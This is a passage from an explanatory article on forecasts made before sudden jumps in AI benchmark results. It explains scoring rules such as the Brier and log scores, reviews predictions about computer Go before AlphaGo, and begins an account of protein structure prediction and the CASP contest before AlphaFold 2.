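# Forecasts made just before sudden jumps in AI benchmark scores, and how they turned out

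## What a forecast of a benchmark result is and how it is scored

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence (AI) research, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Since 2016, the best AI results on several well-known tests have jumped within months after years of slow progress. This happened in the board game Go, the prediction of protein shapes, competition mathematics, and the ARC puzzles (small visual puzzles that most people find easy). Some of these tests were formal benchmarks and others were contests against people. Experts, crowds, paid forecasters and bettors had recorded forecasts shortly before the jumps. How badly they did depends on what they forecast, the form of the forecast, and the rule used to score it.

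### Benchmarks, records and jumps

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a machine learning benchmark as a dataset plus a metric, which a community of researchers adopts as a shared framework for comparing methods. According to the paper, a benchmark was originally a program that buyers ran on several computers to decide which one to purchase. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) adds that nobody may enrich or re-curate the dataset later unless the rules allow it. A forecast of "performance on" a test is incomplete unless it names the metric, because the same dataset can be used in one benchmark that ranks algorithms by accuracy and another that ranks hardware by speed.

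The state of the art is the best score that anyone has credibly reported on a benchmark at a given date. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, describes it as the current top position in a ranking, one of a series with no final goal. Because it is a record, it can fall only if somebody withdraws a result, and it rises only if somebody tries to beat it. A flat curve may therefore mean that the technology has stalled, that the benchmark has reached its ceiling, or that researchers have lost interest, as Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*.

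The same study by Ott and colleagues gives some idea of how common sudden rises are. Of 1,079 state-of-the-art curves from 654 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, 241 (about 22%) lay nearly flat and then shot up, 460 grew more or less continuously, and 378 rose early and then stalled. The study included only curves with at least five entries over at least a year, which excluded neglected benchmarks. The shape of a curve also doesn't show what caused a sudden rise.

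Scaling means improving a system by giving the same kind of method more computation, more data or a larger model. A method-driven jump is a rise far above the earlier trend that observers credit mainly to a new technique rather than to scaling. A useful measure of "far above" comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a collection of historical cases that the research group AI Impacts assembled. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate happened at once, counting 10 to 100 years as a moderate discontinuity and 100 or more as a large one. For example, if a benchmark has been gaining 2 points a year and then gains 30 in one step, the jump equals fifteen years of progress.

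Measuring a jump requires extending the old trend, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* acknowledges that its staff use judgment to do this. Its example from computer chess, a 2007 jump equal to a little over five years of progress at the earlier rate, would not count as even a moderate discontinuity. Many AI benchmarks are only two or three years old when AI systems beat them. With so few data points, a straight line and an exponential curve fit about equally well but give very different sizes for the jump.

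People also often dispute where method ends and scaling begins. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, draw a similar distinction between "grind", which hard work and resources will predictably accomplish, and "insight", which requires a new idea. They think forecasters can predict grind quite well and insight hardly at all, but they call the distinction a matter of degree. Most of the famous jumps involved both. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, quotes the president of the British Go Association, who spoke of a "large, sudden jump in strength" when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Fan Hui. AlphaGo had new training methods and also far more hardware and staff than earlier Go programs, and how much each contributed is still open to argument. PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, is a clearer case of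 scaling. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes it as no more advanced in technique than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, only trained on more powerful computers.

### Kinds of forecast, from weak evidence to strong

Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. These statements differ widely in how much they reveal about what informed people expected, and the table lists them from least to most revealing.

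| Kind of forecast | What goes on record | What one can score |
|---|---|---|
| Remark to a journalist | A sentence, often without a probability | Right or wrong, if the wording is clear enough |
| Show of hands, or a survey | Counts, or a median answer, from a group | Error of the median |
| Private bet | An event, a deadline and odds that two people accept | Who won, plus one bound on each person's probability |
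| Crowd platform | The combined probability or distribution of many people | Every measure below |
| Market price | A probability with traders' money behind it | Brier score, log score |
| Paid contest for full distributions | Each forecaster's whole distribution, under a scoring rule | Every measure below |

A survey reaches more people than a reporter does, but its answers can be unreliable. Alexander recounts that in 2016 Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when machines would outdo human workers. The median answer was 2061 when she asked about "every task" and 2138 when she asked about every occupation, though she considered the two questions equivalent. Most respondents had probably never thought about the matter in those terms, and they faced no penalty for being wrong.

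A private bet fixes that last problem, and it forces two people to write down what would settle the matter. But it shows little about the probabilities they assign. Someone who stakes $10 to win $90 on an event presumably thinks it more than 10% likely, and in general, staking a to win b implies a probability p > a/(a + b). We can't tell whether the bettor believes 11% or 60%. The bet also covers only two people, who sought each other out because they disagreed.

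On a crowd platform such as Metaculus, hundreds of people may forecast the same question and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The published figure is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, it beats most of the individual forecasters. In a prediction market, people bet money on the outcome. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens trades at 8 cents, the market puts the event's probability near 8%. The two sources rank close together, because a crowd platform can collect whole probability distributions, which a simple yes-or-no contract cannot, and because fees and locked-up capital make market prices less reliable near zero, where unlikely events are priced.

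Paid contests are the best kind of forecast because they combine incentives with detail. In 2021, for example, professional forecasters gave full probability distributions for scores on four benchmarks, and the organisers paid them by accuracy. Direct comparisons between kinds of forecast are rare, but *AI forecasting two years in* grades paid forecasters, Metaculus users and participants in a separate tournament on the same benchmarks.

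### Five ways to keep score

Take a question with a numerical answer, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of next year. The simplest forecast is a single number x, the point forecast, which is usually the median of the forecaster's distribution. If the result is y, the error is

|x − y|.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, note that absolute error suits forecasts of a median and squared error suits forecasts of a mean. Neither measure accounts for how sure the forecaster was.

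For that one needs the distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of y or lower. The percentile at which the result fell is

100 × F(y).

A result at the 50th percentile of a forecast is at the median, while a result at the 99th is in the upper tail, meaning the forecaster gave only a 1% chance to a score that high or higher.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster said "10%" on n occasions and the event happened on k of them, calibration requires

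k/n ≈ 0.10,

and likewise for every other probability. For full distributions the test is that the percentiles spread evenly: a tenth of the results below the 10th percentile, a tenth above the 90th, and so on. Calibration alone is a modest virtue. Somebody who quotes the long-run average every time can be perfectly calibrated and tell nobody anything new, so a good score must also reward forecasts that are sharp, meaning narrow.

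The Brier score does both for yes-or-no questions. With p the stated probability, and y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, it is

(p − y)².

Lower is better; zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log₂ p.

With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits. The best possible score is 0, and all others are negative. Statisticians often flip the sign, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) do in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, and Metaculus uses natural logarithms. For a numerical question without bands, the density of the forecast distribution at the result replaces p.

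Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Some other rules reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster's score were simply the probability they gave to the true outcome, and the question were whether a fair die will land on six. The honest forecast is 17%, but Metaculus calculates that it would score 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% would score 0.80. Under the log score, the 17% forecast has the better average.

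Proper scores can still disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress, so the choice of score matters. For sudden jumps there is a good case for the log score. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues that it is the only strictly proper score that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, and that differences in log score translate directly into probabilities. The log score also ranks forecasters the same way whether a benchmark result is reported as accuracy or, for example, as the logarithm of the error rate. Metaculus prefers it because the platform wants to forecast consequential tail events. Its weakness is that a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Metaculus therefore limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1%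 and 99.9%.

### Two forecasters, one median

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 10%, and two forecasters, Ruth and Tomas, predict what it will be in a year. Both give a median of 20%.

| Best score in a year | Ruth | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 50% | 50% |
| 20–30% | 45% | 30% |
| 30–40% | 4.8% | 10.6% |
| 40–60% | 0.1% | 6.4% |
| 60–100% | 0.1% | 3% |

A laboratory then publishes a new technique, and the best score a year later is 52%. If each forecaster's probability is spread evenly within each band, the forecasters' scores are as follows.

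| Measure | Ruth | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the point forecast | 32 points | 32 points |
| Percentile of the result | 99.86th | 94.4th |
| Brier score on "above 40%" | 0.996 | 0.821 |
| Log score on the bands | −9.97 bits | −3.97 bits |

Tomas and Ruth gave the same median forecast, which missed the result by 32 points. Their forecasts differed in the upper percentiles. The result was just below Tomas's 95th percentile but far above Ruth's.

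The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities given to an event that happened, because its worst possible value is 1. If Ruth had given a benchmark score above 40% a one-in-a-million chance instead of 0.2%, her Brier score would have been only 0.004 worse, but her log score on that question would have dropped by another 11 bits.

The log-score gap of 6 bits means that Tomas gave the actual band 2⁶ = 64 times the probability that Ruth gave it. Someone who trusted the two distributions equally beforehand should now favour Tomas's by 64 to 1.

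Wide tails lower a forecaster's score in years without a jump, however. When the result lands between 20% and 30%, Ruth scores about 0.58 bits more than Tomas, because she put 45% there and he put 30%. She would need a little over ten such years to make up for what she lost in the one year with a jump. Whether Tomas made a better forecast or was just lucky depends on how often jumps happen.

### One surprise, and the need for a date

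Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so the 52% result does not show that Tomas is well calibrated, or that Ruth in general is not. A perfectly calibrated forecaster sees one result in twenty above the 95th percentile, and over twenty independent questions the chance of at least one such result is 64%. Ruth's miss was more extreme, since a result at or above her 99.86th percentile should occur only about once in 700 forecasts. It is fair to conclude that her distribution was too narrow on this question, but the miss is much weaker evidence about her other forecasts. Several misses can also come from a single mistake, as when one new technique raises scores on three benchmarks in the same summer and a forecaster failed to foresee it.

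Judging forecasts only on startling outcomes can favour forecasters who exaggerate. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared two hypothetical forecasters. Both knew the centre of the distribution behind each outcome, but the first forecast that value and the second always added 2.5 to it. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the second's was 2.51. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the second did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. AI Impacts (2019) admits that it picked its episodes because they looked sudden, and any collection picked that way has the same bias.

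A forecast must also have a due date, or it can never be wrong. It should record the day it was made as well, because otherwise nobody can tell what the forecaster knew, and "about six years away" may be only a habit of speech. Alexander cites Platt's law, the observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. When Grace repeated her 2016 survey in 2022, the median forecast across the same 32 milestones had moved three years later. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander judges exactly right, but those surveyed in 2022 said 2025. Only the words written at the time should count, because people misremember their own failed predictions as correct, according to Armstrong and colleagues.

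The outcome of a question about the state of the art on a benchmark can depend on the exact day it closes. *AI forecasting one year in* reports that in the 2021 contest, the decisive result on one benchmark came out on the day the question fell due. Questions of the form "by 2030" have a different problem, because they can resolve yes early but can resolve no only at the deadline. If the platform scored only the days before the event, users could raise their scores by starting near 100% and drifting down. Metaculus therefore gives a score of zero for every day between an early yes and the planned closing date. As a result, someone who correctly forecast a jump that came four years before the deadline may get only a small score.

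## Predictions about computer Go before AlphaGo, 1997 to 2016

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Until October 2015 no program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start. That month AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, won all five formal games against the European champion Fan Hui. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, perhaps the strongest player of the previous decade, by four games to one.

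People had been guessing the date of such a win for almost twenty years, mostly in articles, books and remarks to journalists. They rarely attached a probability, so their guesses can be scored only by how many years off they were. Forecasts with probabilities begin in December 2015, after DeepMind had won its first match but before it announced the result.

### Why Go looked out of reach

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by brute force. It examined about 200 million positions a second and graded each one by adding up the value of the pieces and some positional bonuses. Feng-hsiung Hsu, its chief engineer, explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) why Go was harder for computers than chess. A Go player has about 200 moves to choose from on an average turn, nearly ten times as many as a chess player, so the number of possible continuations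 grows much faster. A program also can't grade a Go position by counting stones, because it must first work out which stones the opponent could still capture.

Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu up to 1 kyu and then from 1 to 7 dan. One rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan with much smaller steps. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) used ratings and handicaps to estimate that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, with faster hardware accounting for around half of the gain. Progress varied a lot from year to year. In the Ing challenge matches, which pitted the best program against strong teenagers, the record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and didn't change during another three-year period. Most of the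 programs were written by one or two people or a university group.

From 2006 many programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom had devised. The method evaluates a position by playing many partly random games from there to the end and counting the wins, so it needs no human-written formula for what a good position looks like.

### Forecasts from difficulty and forecasts from trends

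Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton, made the most pessimistic forecast, telling The New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat humans at Go. According to a later article by the same reporter, which the Deccan Herald reprinted in 2016, Hut's reason was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. This was evidence of how weak the programs were in 1997, but it had little bearing on how fast they would improve. Hut conceded in 2016 that he had been "way off".

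David Levy's case is more instructive because he had an excellent record in chess. In 1968, as Scottish champion, he bet £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. He later correctly named 1997 as the first year in which a program would beat the reigning world champion. For Go, he recounts in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he had been telling people since the 1990s that world-champion level would take until "2035 or thereabouts". Strong Go players often can't explain why one position is better than another, so Levy inferred that programmers couldn't get the knowledge they needed to make rapid progress. But AlphaGo learned from the players' moves and didn't need their explanations.

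Hsu disagreed with the pessimists, writing in 2007 that engineers could build a world-champion-level machine within ten years using the same brute-force approach as Deep Blue. He showed how a program could prune the tree of moves and reuse its analysis of local fights, and he estimated that custom chips could search 100 trillion positions a second, at least 100,000 times as many as Deep Blue at its theoretical peak. AlphaGo reached that level within the ten years, but by a different method. It relied on Monte Carlo techniques, which Hsu had speculated wouldn't play a significant role in beating the best humans.

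In the late 2000s, Robert Hearn, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, estimated that it would take about 32 years for a computer to beat a professional at Go without a handicap. *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn's message to a computer-Go mailing list, started from a remark by one of the programmers of MoGo, then a leading program, that MoGo won 63% of its games against a version with half the computing power. Hearn took that to be worth half a stone, so a full stone would need four times the power, or about four years of hardware progress. A professional who had just lost to MoGo after giving it nine stones thought that eight would be hard, so Hearn multiplied four years by eight stones.

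Hearn found this estimate surprisingly long, since ten years seemed intuitively reasonable to him, and he guessed that better algorithms might shorten it by a decade. His intuition was much closer than his calculation, which held the method fixed. Grace later measured progress of one stone a year from hardware and software together, and at that rate eight stones take eight years.

Extrapolating the overall trend worked better, but the forecast depended on how far programs were assumed to be from the top human players. Brundage reports that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated computer Go progress and projected a crossover to superhuman play in four years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and he concluded that if this continued they might beat the world champion in about a decade. That implies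 a gap of about ten ranks. But in 2014 exhibition matches, programs usually received a four-stone handicap against professionals, which at the same rate would put the crossover in 2018.

Bostrom had reason for caution, because progress had slowed. In June 2011, when the program Zen had just reached 5 dan on the online server KGS, 19 of 30 voters in the Go forum poll *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011) expected a program to hold 6 dan within a year, and one reached that rank by the following March. In the next poll, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), 22 of 27 expected a steady 7 dan within two years, and one poster projected it for September 2012. According to Brundage, an experimental version of Zen entered the 7-dan range only in January 2016, and only briefly. These amateurs were therefore too optimistic by almost two years or more, while others forecasting Go in the same period were too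 pessimistic by decades.

### The show of hands in June 2012

The best-known group forecast came from the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of Alan Turing's hundredth birthday in June 2012. The organisers had scheduled 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. During a panel, someone asked Ken Thompson, the inventor of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess, when computers would beat people at Go. Thompson replied that around 1980, at a world computer chess championship, somebody had asked the participants when a computer would beat the world chess champion, and everyone but him had been far too optimistic. He didn't say how his own forecast had turned out. He had expected a computer to win by 2011, and Deep Blue won in 1997.

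The moderator then polled the room, counting down from 90 years in steps of ten. People raised their hands along the way, including some at 50 years and a fair number at ten. When he asked who thought it would take less than ten years, one man stood up and the audience laughed. The man said he had based his forecast on what he was seeing elsewhere in AI, such as the analysis of facial expressions. AlphaGo beat Lee three years and nine months later.

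The video of the session leaves some doubt about what people were voting for. "Ninety years" could mean "within ninety years" or "about ninety years from now", and the reactions suggest that people interpreted it differently. Someone who expected a win in eight or nine years could reasonably have raised a hand at "ten" and lowered it at "less than ten", taking the latter to mean very soon. Many people never raised a hand. Thompson had also just told a story warning against optimism, and starting at 90 may have pushed the answers upward. The room was clearly too pessimistic, but the show of hands isn't enough to calculate a median, and the audience was made up of general computer scientists rather than Go programmers.

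### Ten years, or five

Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, which was among the strongest Go programs in the world. For a Wired article published in May 2014, Alan Levinovitz asked him when a machine would beat a professional without a handicap. Coulom said "maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like to make predictions. Levinovitz thought even this might be too optimistic. The blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reproduced long extracts from the article. In the comments, a reader named Alex Lamb asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning on Go, though he didn't expect such a program to match the best existing ones. Another reader thought ten years was about right but hard to predict, because the budget for Go research was so small.

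DeepMind's program combined the two techniques that Lamb named, and public signs that they might work appeared within months. In December 2014, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported a neural network that had learned from a database of professional games. It chose each move from the board position without any search, and it beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games. MIT Technology Review ran a headline that month predicting that such networks would thrash the best human players.

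At an AI conference in 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said at most five years. Brundage also recalls that game-AI experts at a gathering around the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. He published both recollections in March 2016, after the Fan Hui match had become public, so they are weaker evidence than Coulom's remark, which was in print seventeen months before that match.

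| Forecaster | Date | Form | Forecast | Compared with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | Remark to a journalist | Perhaps 100 years or more | About 80 years too late |
| David Levy | 1990s to 2016 | Repeated public statement | About 2035 | 19 years too late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | October 2007 | Magazine article | Possible within 10 years | Right, 19 months to spare |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Trend extrapolation | 4 years | 1 year too early |
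| Turing centenary audience | June 2012 | Show of hands | Nearly all: 10 years or more | 6 years or more too late |
| Rémi Coulom | May 2014 | Remark to a journalist | Maybe 10 years | About 8½ years too late |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | Trend extrapolation in a book | About 10 years | About 8 years too late |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | Answer to a colleague | At most 5 years | Right |

The table compares each forecast with the Lee match, except Coulom's, whose question the Fan Hui match settled. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers May 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. By her date, Yamashita's forecast was two years too early and Hsu's was still correct. Hsu's and Bowling's forecasts were also easier to get right than the others, because "within ten years" and "at most five" are upper limits, and a high enough limit is almost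 certain to hold.

### How AlphaGo chooses a move

DeepMind built AlphaGo in stages, mainly from neural networks. A neural network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, which training changes until the network's outputs fit the examples.

1. **Policy network.** The team took positions from games that strong players had played on KGS and trained a network to predict the human's next move. For a position s, the network outputs a probability P(s, a) for each possible move a.
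2. **Self-play.** A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's moves less so.
3. **Value network.** From the self-play games the team drew positions together with the eventual winner, and trained another network to estimate the outcome v(s), from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. This gave the program the judgment of whole positions that Hsu and Levy had thought so hard to write down.
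4. **Tree search.** During a game, AlphaGo explores continuations with a version of Coulom's Monte Carlo tree search. At each step down the tree it picks the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average result of the continuations that began with move a, N is the number of times the search has tried that move, and c sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried moves, which in the full formula also grows with the total number of tries. The search therefore starts with moves that a strong human might play and shifts towards moves that have turned out well. When it reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played out to the end, and uses the average to update Q for every move on the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the search tried most often.

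The policy network limits how many moves the search considers, and the value network reduces how far ahead it has to look. The search takes its prior move probabilities, P, from the network trained on human games. Self-play mattered mostly because it produced the games used to train the value network.

### What the crowds expected

DeepMind kept AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui secret until 27 January 2016, when Nature published its paper on the program. Five weeks earlier, Metaculus had opened a question on whether an AI would beat a professionally ranked human at Go in 2016. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the crowd's forecast rose from 30% to 90% after the announcement. It didn't go higher because users disagreed about whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count.

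The crowd's forecast of 30% before the news was good by the standards of the time. Someone who thought the event equally likely every year, with even odds of its happening within ten, would have given any single year about 7%, which scores about two bits worse. But the crowd's baseline score on Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) was −4.4. This score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p) for an event that happens, averaged over the life of the question, so a constant 50% scores zero. The crowd's score was close to zero because its forecast was near 30%, which scores −74, for about as long as it was near 90%, which scores +85.

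Good Judgment Open, a platform where anyone can forecast, opened a question on the match against Lee on 2 February. On 8 March, the day before the first game, its forecasters gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning, a figure that had been fairly stable for a month. The Metaculus forecast was 64%. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) now displays a final forecast of 98% from 571 forecasters, but that figure dates from 12 March, when AlphaGo was already two games ahead.

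Go players were more doubtful of AlphaGo than these crowds were. In the forum poll *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, 80 of 113 voters picked Lee, 23 picked AlphaGo and 10 called it too close. One poster estimated Elo ratings of about 3,100 for the published version of AlphaGo and 3,500 for Lee. A 400-point Elo gap gives the weaker player about one chance in eleven of winning a game, and less than a 1% chance of winning a five-game match. Backing Lee was therefore reasonable on the published evidence, but the voters couldn't see how much AlphaGo had improved since October.

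Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, later recalled that superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee, and that he had bet on their side. Critics said the 65% and 64% forecasts showed that he had misremembered. Yudkowsky replied that both forecasts came from platforms open to everyone and that he had meant superforecasters in particular, and he linked to a comment on Good Judgment Open as an example.

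The forecaster in that exchange, whom another user addressed as a superforecaster, had lowered his forecast from 10% to 5%. He argued that Lee was in a different league from Fan Hui, who had won two of the five informal games. Chess computers had needed nine years to get from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov, so five months seemed to him far too short. The other user asked why DeepMind would offer a $1 million prize and choose a date in March if it expected to lose. The superforecaster didn't want to read much into this, and he warned others against copying him because his recent Brier scores had been awful.

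His 5% forecast gets a log score of −4.3 bits, compared with −0.6 for the crowd's 65%. But one person's forecast doesn't show what superforecasters believed as a group. Many Metaculus users did say 20%, but more than 80% of all users gave a higher probability. Another participant in the dispute suggested that Yudkowsky might be remembering forecasts from before the January announcement, though Yudkowsky dates the 20% figure to February.

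Crowds could also overreact to early results. When AlphaGo led Lee Sedol by two games, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of "yes" on the question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* Lee won the fourth game.

### Did AlphaGo come a decade early?

Google's announcement of the win over Fan Hui, *AlphaGo* (2016), said experts had predicted that a computer would need at least another ten years to beat an elite professional. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) made a milder claim in *From games to biology and beyond*, writing that the win came a decade before "many experts" thought possible. The forecasts of Coulom and Bostrom fit these accounts, but those of Hsu, Yamashita and Bowling don't. Just before the Lee match, Brundage wrote that he knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on computer Go and that the ten-year claim was arguably cherry-picked.

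He also argued that much of the surprise came from the resources DeepMind put in. His hardware figures compare ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks much faster.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, largest distributed version | 1,920 | 280 |
| AlphaGo, single machine used in DeepMind's main comparison | 48 | 8 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version | 48 | 1 |
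| Facebook's darkfmcts3, largest version | 8 | 64 |
| Crazy Stone | slightly fewer than 48 | 0 |

More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, the distance from amateur to professional. Going from one GPU to 280 is about eight doublings, so each doubling added roughly 100 points, close to what Grace found for older programs. The smallest version would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. DeepMind's comparison also left out the newest programs, which had already begun to use neural networks. Facebook's program, built by one or two people, had gained two to three dan within a few months.

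AlphaGo also benefited from its team of 15 to 20 people, some of whom knew Go deeply, and from a large set of human games from KGS. Brundage thought nobody could tell how much those games had helped until DeepMind trained a program without them. DeepMind did so in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself and after three days won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. The human games were therefore convenient but not necessary, which weakens this part of Brundage's argument.

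The contribution of hardware is harder to settle, because extra machines help only a program that can use them. Grace reproduces tests of the program Pachi in which each doubling of computation brought a smaller gain than the last, and clusters without fast shared memory did even worse. Brundage himself suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster of AlphaGo's size to separate the effect of hardware from that of method. Without that experiment, nobody can say how much of the 800 points came from the machines and how much from a method that could use them. A poster in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* noted that AlphaGo itself was only slightly stronger with 280 GPUs than with 112.

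The diminishing returns from added hardware affect Brundage's own forecast for the Lee match. DeepMind had measured AlphaGo's rating at two seconds per move. Brundage extended its hardware trend to the equivalent of five minutes per move and got a rating of about 3,500, which was Lee's level. That is 150 times the computation, or a little over seven doublings, so each doubling had to add about 55 points at the top of the range, where returns were already shrinking. Brundage acknowledged that returns might not continue at the same rate. He also expected DeepMind to improve the algorithm, and he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning without stating a probability. AlphaGo won, but this doesn't confirm the hardware projection, because the algorithm had also improved.

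Zen's results give a rough measure of how early AlphaGo was. In 2012 Zen beat the professional Takemiya Masaki with four handicap stones. On 23 March 2016, eight days after the Lee match ended, it beat another professional, Kobayashi Koichi, with three. At the long-run rate of one stone a year, Zen would have closed the remaining gap in about 2019. At its 2012–2016 rate of one stone in four years, it would have taken until 2028. By this measure AlphaGo arrived between three and twelve years ahead of the small-team trend. The range is uncertain because two exhibition wins don't show the smallest handicap with which Zen could have won, but it includes both Brundage's "few years ahead of schedule" and DeepMind's estimate of a decade.

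The disagreement is therefore partly about what the forecasters should have been predicting. Coulom's estimate of ten years may have been fair for people like him, working alone or in pairs. To forecast when any machine would win, he also needed to account for the chance that a rich company would put a large team on the problem. Brundage wanted forecasters to state separate ranges for different levels of effort, data and hardware. Among the forecasts in the first table, only Hsu's assumed a large purpose-built project. A machine did win by his deadline, but not with the method he expected.

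## What structural biologists expected before AlphaFold 2, 2018 to 2020

In November 2020 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaFold 2 had predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratories measure them. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen postulated that the order of the amino acids fully determines the shape, so a computer should be able to work out the shape from the order. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) cites an estimate that a typical protein could fold in about 10³⁰⁰ ways, which is too many for a computer to try. Laboratories can measure shapes, for example with X-rays, but a single protein can take years. By 2020 they had measured about 170,000 shapes, while databases held 180 million amino acid sequences.

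Dozens of academic groups had worked on protein structure for decades, whereas only a handful of researchers had worked on Go. A contest measured the groups' progress every two years, but they left almost no forecasts that gave a date.

### The CASP contest and its score

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting structures, but some of them may have already known the answers. John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists therefore started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) in 1994. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not published, or are about to solve. They send out only the sequences, and participants usually have three weeks to submit models. Independent assessors then compare the models with the laboratory structures, knowing each group only by a number. The proteins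 change every time, which prevents anyone from training a program on the answers but means that a rise in scores can partly reflect easier proteins.

The main score is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and check the position of one particular carbon atom in each amino acid. They count the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometre), and take the average:

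GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

For example, if 50% of the atoms are within 1 Å, 70% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å, the score is 77. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough guide to what the scores mean. The table adds Moult's informal threshold of 90 to this guide.

| GDT_TS | Quality of the model |
|---|---|
| About 20 | Largely random |
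| About 50 | Correct overall fold |
| About 70 | Accurate overall and locally |
| Above 80 | More and more details correct |
| About 90 | Competitive with experiment, by Moult's informal standard |
| Above 95 | As accurate as a model built from experimental data |

Because laboratory structures contain errors too, even a perfect method would rarely score 100.

A protein's structure is easier to predict when the protein resembles one with a known structure, because a program can copy from the known one. The hardest proteins in the CASP contest, called free-modelling targets, have no such template. Progress across the contest largely stopped after 2002, and Lupas and colleagues recall that some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. Crow writes in *Go with the fold*, a Chemistry World feature, that the organisers were close to abandoning the contest until 2014, when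 David Baker's group began to get its predictions almost right. Crow reports that some researchers then thought a solution might come "pretty soon", which is too vague to score as a forecast.

Progress picked up again when programs began to use evolutionary data. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and one mutates, the other often mutates too, which keeps the shape stable. By comparing versions of a protein from many species, a program can find pairs that change together and infer that they are close in space. Statistical methods from around 2010 made these inferences much more reliable, and neural networks improved them further. The 2021 review *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that the best group's precision on its most confident contact predictions for amino acids far apart in the chain rose from 26.7% in 2014 to 74.4% in 2018.

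### AlphaFold's first contest and AlQuraishi's forecast

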